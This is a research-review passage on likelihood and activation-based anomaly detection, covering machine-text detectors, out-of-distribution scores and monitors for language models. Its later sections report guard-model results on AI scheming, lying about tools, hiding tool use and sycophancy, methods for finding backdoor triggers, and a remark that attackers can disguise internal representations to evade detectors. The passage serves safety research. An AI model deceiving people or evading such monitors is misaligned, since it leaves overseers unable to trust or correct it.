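Detectors of machine-written text usually treat low perplexity, rather than high, as a sign that a model wrote the text. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) tested this on two question-answering datasets, HC3 and ELI5, using small models such as GPT-2 to compute perplexity. The median perplexity of the machine-written answers was 0.24 to 0.45 times that of the human ones. The AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.93 in nearly all conditions, and a larger GPT-2 did no better overall than a small one.

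*DetectAnyLLM* (2025) reports the opposite for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Likelihood had an AUROC of 0.291 on text that Claude had generated and 0.374 on human text that Claude had polished. Both scores are below 0.5, which means the detector usually rated purely human text as more machine-like than Claude's output.

In the experiments with GPT-2 Large, text from beam search had a far lower perplexity than human text, but randomly sampled text from the same model had a higher one. Whether machine text looks more predictable than human text therefore depends on how the program picks its tokens, and probably also on the subject, the style and the model that computes the perplexity. It is unclear which of these explains the result with Claude.

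Detectors that rely on low perplexity can also mistake conventional human writing for machine-written text. In *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026), a detector based on plain likelihood rated formal human writing as more machine-like than informal human writing, with an AUROC of 0.78. A correction that compares the text's likelihood with the likelihood expected for human text under the model reduced the AUROC to 0.51, close to chance.

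The same paper tried a second language model, a GPT-2 fine-tuned on human writing, as the reference. This raised the AUROC from 0.838 to 0.992 for telling machine text apart from New York Times articles. The higher figure is for the best weighting of the two models, so it is probably somewhat optimistic.

Correcting for predictability doesn't always restore the right ranking. The fully corrected score in that experiment corresponds to an existing detector, Fast-DetectGPT. In the tests with Claude, Fast-DetectGPT had AUROCs of 0.405 on generated text and 0.347 on polished text, both still below chance. *DetectAnyLLM* introduces a detector that learns from examples of machine-written text, and it reached 0.910 on the polished text.

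### Memorised text

A model tends to give high likelihoods to passages it has memorised from its training data, so researchers can use likelihood to look for memorised text. But a passage can also have a high likelihood because it is easy to predict. For example, a sentence repeated fifty times has a low perplexity whether or not it was in the training data.

One correction compares the likelihood with the text's compressed length, as Serrà and colleagues did for images. Suppose a repeated sentence takes 50 bits under the model and 250 bits in a compressed file, while a memorised paragraph takes 100 bits under the model and 2,000 in the file. By likelihood alone, the repeated sentence looks more familiar. But the sentence takes a fifth as many bits under the model as in the file, and the paragraph only a twentieth, so the ratio correctly identifies the paragraph as the memorised text.

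A compressor exploits repetition but contains almost no information about language, so ordinary fluent prose takes far fewer bits under a good language model than in a compressed file, even if the model hasn't memorised it. A second language model is a better reference because it can also predict ordinary grammar and common knowledge. Comparing the two models then identifies text that the first predicts unusually well. This works only if the second model hasn't memorised the same passage, which is hard to ensure for text that appears in many places on the web.

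## What did the episode change in anomaly detection and AI safety?

Most of the prominent detectors for images now score a classifier's outputs or internal features rather than an image's likelihood under a generative model. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* lists nine notable deep-learning methods for out-of-distribution detection from 2016 to 2021, of which eight score a classifier's outputs and one scores its features.

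The reversal can't have started this shift, because two of the nine methods are older than 2018. One is the softmax baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel. Hendrycks wrote in his doctoral thesis that it "outperformed p(x) models", meaning density models. The 2018 results probably strengthened an existing preference.

### Scores from a classifier

Softmax confidence ignores part of what a classifier computes. If $f_k(x)$ is the score for class $k$, adding the same number to every score leaves the confidence unchanged. The energy score keeps this information:

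$$E(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$$

A high energy marks an input as foreign. Class scores of 5, 1 and 0 and class scores of 10, 6 and 5 both give a confidence of 98%, but their energies are −5.0 and −10.0, so the first input looks more foreign. However, ordinary classifier training depends only on the softmax probabilities and doesn't control the overall level of the scores, so it doesn't guarantee that foreign inputs get higher energies.

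Other detectors use the features in the layer just before the class scores. The Mahalanobis detector fits a Gaussian to each class and measures the distance to the nearest class mean. A nearest-neighbour detector measures the distance to the closest stored training example, without assuming that the data follow a particular distribution. The similarity score that Kim and Yoon tested on its own was of this kind, and it recognised house numbers almost perfectly.

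These scores work less well on harder images. Li and colleagues tested 14 classifiers trained on ImageNet. With thresholds set to accept 95% of ImageNet images, scores based on the classifiers' outputs, including the energy score, also accepted over 60% of out-of-distribution images on average. In a smaller experiment, a network trained to classify only aeroplanes, cats and trucks did not need to learn what distinguishes dogs from cats, and the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of just 0.537 on dogs.

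They estimated how much of the error a better score could remove by training a linear classifier on the features of both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images, which a real detector can't do. Even with features from the largest network they tested, the classifier's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was below 0.95. A nonlinear classifier might do better, so this isn't a strict limit.

On text, likelihood sometimes detects unfamiliar data better than feature distances do. Hofmann and colleagues compared detectors on Pythia-160M, a small language model. They treated its training data, a broad text collection called the Pile, as familiar and text from five other sources as foreign. Averaged over the five sources, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.776, the Mahalanobis distance 0.678 and nearest neighbours 0.653. Their own method reached 0.867, but a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar text also accepted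 56% of foreign text. In the earlier summarisation tests, a feature distance easily beat perplexity. A single Gaussian probably describes the features of BBC articles much better than those of a collection as varied as the Pile.

### A density on features is still a density

When it fits a single Gaussian, the Mahalanobis detector still uses Bishop's rule, but applies it to a classifier's features rather than to pixels. Those features discard much of the pixel detail, so the predictability of neighbouring pixels no longer dominates the score. Flows trained on pretrained features did much better than flows trained on pixels for the same reason.

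The entropy identity still applies, however. Foreign features that cluster tightly near the centre of the familiar ones get a higher density than most familiar features. This may have happened with posts from the forum 4chan in the Pythia experiment, where the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.353 and perplexity 0.651.

The objection in *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection*, that density depends on the choice of coordinates, also carries over to features.

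The features that matter for detection also depend on the out-of-distribution data, not just the in-distribution data. Li and colleagues raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average by keeping only the feature directions most useful for a given out-of-distribution dataset. But the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and on photographs of plants and animals.

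How much weight a detector should give to directions with little variation depends on the anomaly. In Li and colleagues' image experiments, detection improved as they reduced this weight. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) amplifies these directions instead, on the grounds that inputs that trigger misbehaviour cause their largest unusual shifts there.

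One response is to subtract a background distance, as in the relative distance already used for summaries and translations. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) describes the aim as separating what is new to the task from what is only rare. Like other likelihood ratios, the relative distance needs a suitable reference.

### Where density monitoring works

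Factory inspection suits density models because normal products look alike and defects are rare. The survey includes CutPaste, a 2021 method that trains a network to recognise artificially altered images, fits a Gaussian to the network's features, and uses the log-density as the anomaly score.

Tables of measurements are another good case, even without learned features, as the results on ADBench and card fraud showed.

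Plain likelihood did worse on medical data. On magnetic resonance scans, it performed close to chance and improved only with a reference model.

These are all benchmark results, but a deployed monitor also has to keep false alarms low. A VAE that caught 95% of card frauds also flagged about one in six normal payments. That false alarm rate might be acceptable for a first filter before a more careful check, but not for blocking payments.

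### What safety researchers took from it

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had discussed density estimates before anyone reported the reversal. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, gave anomaly detection a larger role. They wanted detectors to warn operators of hazards and flag new kinds of misuse, with few enough false alarms that operators wouldn't start ignoring them. They also suggested that anomaly detectors could help reveal when a model is being deceptive.

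*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* doesn't discuss the reversal. It says the central challenge is that networks don't learn representations suited to anomalies they have never seen. Of the four 2018 papers, it cites only the one on outlier exposure, which Hendrycks also co-wrote. It cites that paper for a different problem, which is that detectors for large images can't reliably recognise random noise. Pixel likelihood works well for at least one kind of random noise, since Glow and PixelCNN++ both detected Gaussian noise perfectly in 2018. The agenda's diagnosis fits the later evidence about pixels and features, but there is little sign that the reversal led to that diagnosis.

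Later papers also describe the 2018 findings more broadly than they were first reported. The survey states that autoregressive models give abnormal samples higher likelihoods, which makes them weak at anomaly detection in general. The 2018 experiments showed this only for some pairs of datasets, and usually not when the two datasets were swapped. Likelihood has since worked well for detecting anomalies in tabular data. Nalisnick and colleagues had said only that there might be a fundamental limitation.

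Li and colleagues cite three of the 2018 papers as evidence of the failure, although two of them mainly proposed detectors. Choi and colleagues reported that their ensembles beat other methods on most common tests, but other groups couldn't reproduce this result. Zhang and colleagues list the Choi paper among the sources of the typical-set hypothesis, although Choi and colleagues had thought it premature to treat typicality as the only explanation.

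### Unusual activations in language models

Several recently proposed detectors look for anomalies in a language model's activations, the vectors that each layer computes for every token. They record the activations for ordinary text and flag inputs whose activations differ too much from those.

Some of this work is called mechanistic anomaly detection, an idea that *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) traces to Christiano and Xu in 2022. The aim is to detect when a model produces its output through an unusual internal process, without having to understand that process.

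In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether anomaly detectors can help a guard model, a classifier that labels conversations as safe or unsafe. They trained the guard on a restricted set of conversations and tested it on seven kinds of misconduct absent from that set. They then added an anomaly score to the guard's score, using either perplexity or the Mahalanobis distance of the guard's activations, both with the safe training conversations as the reference.

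The table shows the percentage of conversations flagged by monitors based on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. At the thresholds used, the monitors wrongly flag 1% of familiar safe conversations.

| Conversations | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 61.1 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
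| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8 | 0.1 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 45.7 | 47.7 | 51.4 |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9 | 58.6 | 53.8 | 59.9 |
| Controlling the user | 82.7 | 88.1 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
| Average of the seven | 31.3 | 36.3 | 38.1 | 39.2 |
| Safe conversations in Swahili | 0.0 | 10.9 | 98.4 | 97.8 |

Feng and colleagues report averages of 38.8% for the guard alone and 45.7% with both scores. Those figures include unsafe conversations of a familiar kind, but the improvement is similar without them. In another model family, a 1.5-billion-parameter guard paired with an anomaly detector did at least as well as a guard 20 times larger without one.

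The last row is harder to reconcile with the monitor's purpose, because with the Mahalanobis distance the monitor flagged nearly every harmless conversation in Swahili but fewer than one in ten conversations in which the assistant lied about tools or hid its use of them. As with the images of house numbers, the score responded mainly to a difference that had little to do with what the researchers wanted to detect.

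Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the reference data reduced the false alarm rate from 98.4% to 7.6% without lowering the average detection rate. This repair needs little data, but developers can apply it only to kinds of harmless text they have already come across.

**Unsafe answers.** Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, fitted detectors to about 206,000 safe examples for each of six language models. The anomalies were harmful content, hateful language and adversarial attacks. Their simpler detector works as follows:

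1. Record the model's activations at the last token of its own response.
2. Convert them with a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each activation vector using a small number of active features out of many thousands.
3. Sort the safe examples into clusters, and keep only the features that are active most often.
4. Score a new response by its distance from the nearest cluster centre, and flag it if the distance is large.

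The AUROC ranged from 0.762 to 0.937, depending on the model. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the detector caught between 26% and 68% of unsafe examples, averaged over the three categories. A classifier trained on labelled unsafe examples caught between 88% and 96%.

Chen and colleagues argue that sparse local structure makes detection possible, but explicitly using sparse features added little in a comparison on the five larger models. Their simpler detector had an average AUROC of 0.904, and an ordinary mixture of Gaussians fitted to the raw activations had 0.903.

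The detector again did badly on new kinds of harmless text. At the same threshold, it flagged between 12% and 92% of safe examples from two sources it hadn't seen, a set of sentence-completion questions and a collection of helpful conversations. When the test included these as safe examples, the AUROC fell below 0.5 for three of the six models.

Chen and colleagues then adjusted the scores in each cluster using 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new harmless data. This raised the simpler detector's AUROC to at least 0.962 and reduced false alarms on the new sources to at most 4.1%. The adjustment used about 540 labelled examples from the same two harmless sources, as well as examples of the attacks the detector was later tested on. The improvement therefore shows that the detector adapts easily, but not that it recognises unknown dangers. Chen and colleagues don't recommend the detector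 as a replacement for supervised safety systems.

*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) measures the distance from a prompt to both the safe and the unsafe prompts in a guard's training data, and flags it only if it is far from both. The guard therefore has to catch attacks that resemble the unsafe prompts it was trained on. *TrajGuard* (2026) fits one Gaussian to benign activations and another to malicious ones. This is close to a likelihood ratio, and relies on new attacks resembling known ones.

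*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) uses a second language model as the reference to look for behaviour that a model shows only under narrow conditions, such as when a secret trigger phrase appears. The method fine-tunes a public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on a small set of harmless text, then measures how far the two models still differ on other prompts. The harmless text is very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the public model doesn't learn the hidden behaviour.

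Haselhorst and colleagues report that the difference between the two models is large for the trigger and for prompts with a similar meaning, so a defender doesn't have to guess the exact phrase. The method depends on the harmless text covering the model's ordinary behaviour. If it doesn't, the two models may also differ on prompts that are merely unusual.

Detection can be much harder when the anomaly lies in the model's behaviour rather than in an unusual kind of text. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tested models trained to answer differently in particular contexts. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the Mahalanobis distance, averaged over layers, gave AUROCs of 0.525 and 0.549 for two models. Using the distance from a single layer of the second model gave an AUROC of 0.726, but a user would have to know in advance which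 layer to choose. A different anomaly score gave an AUROC of 0.814 on the second model but only 0.571 on the first.

Attackers can also disguise a network's internal representations to avoid detectors of this kind, as in several studies cited by *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*.
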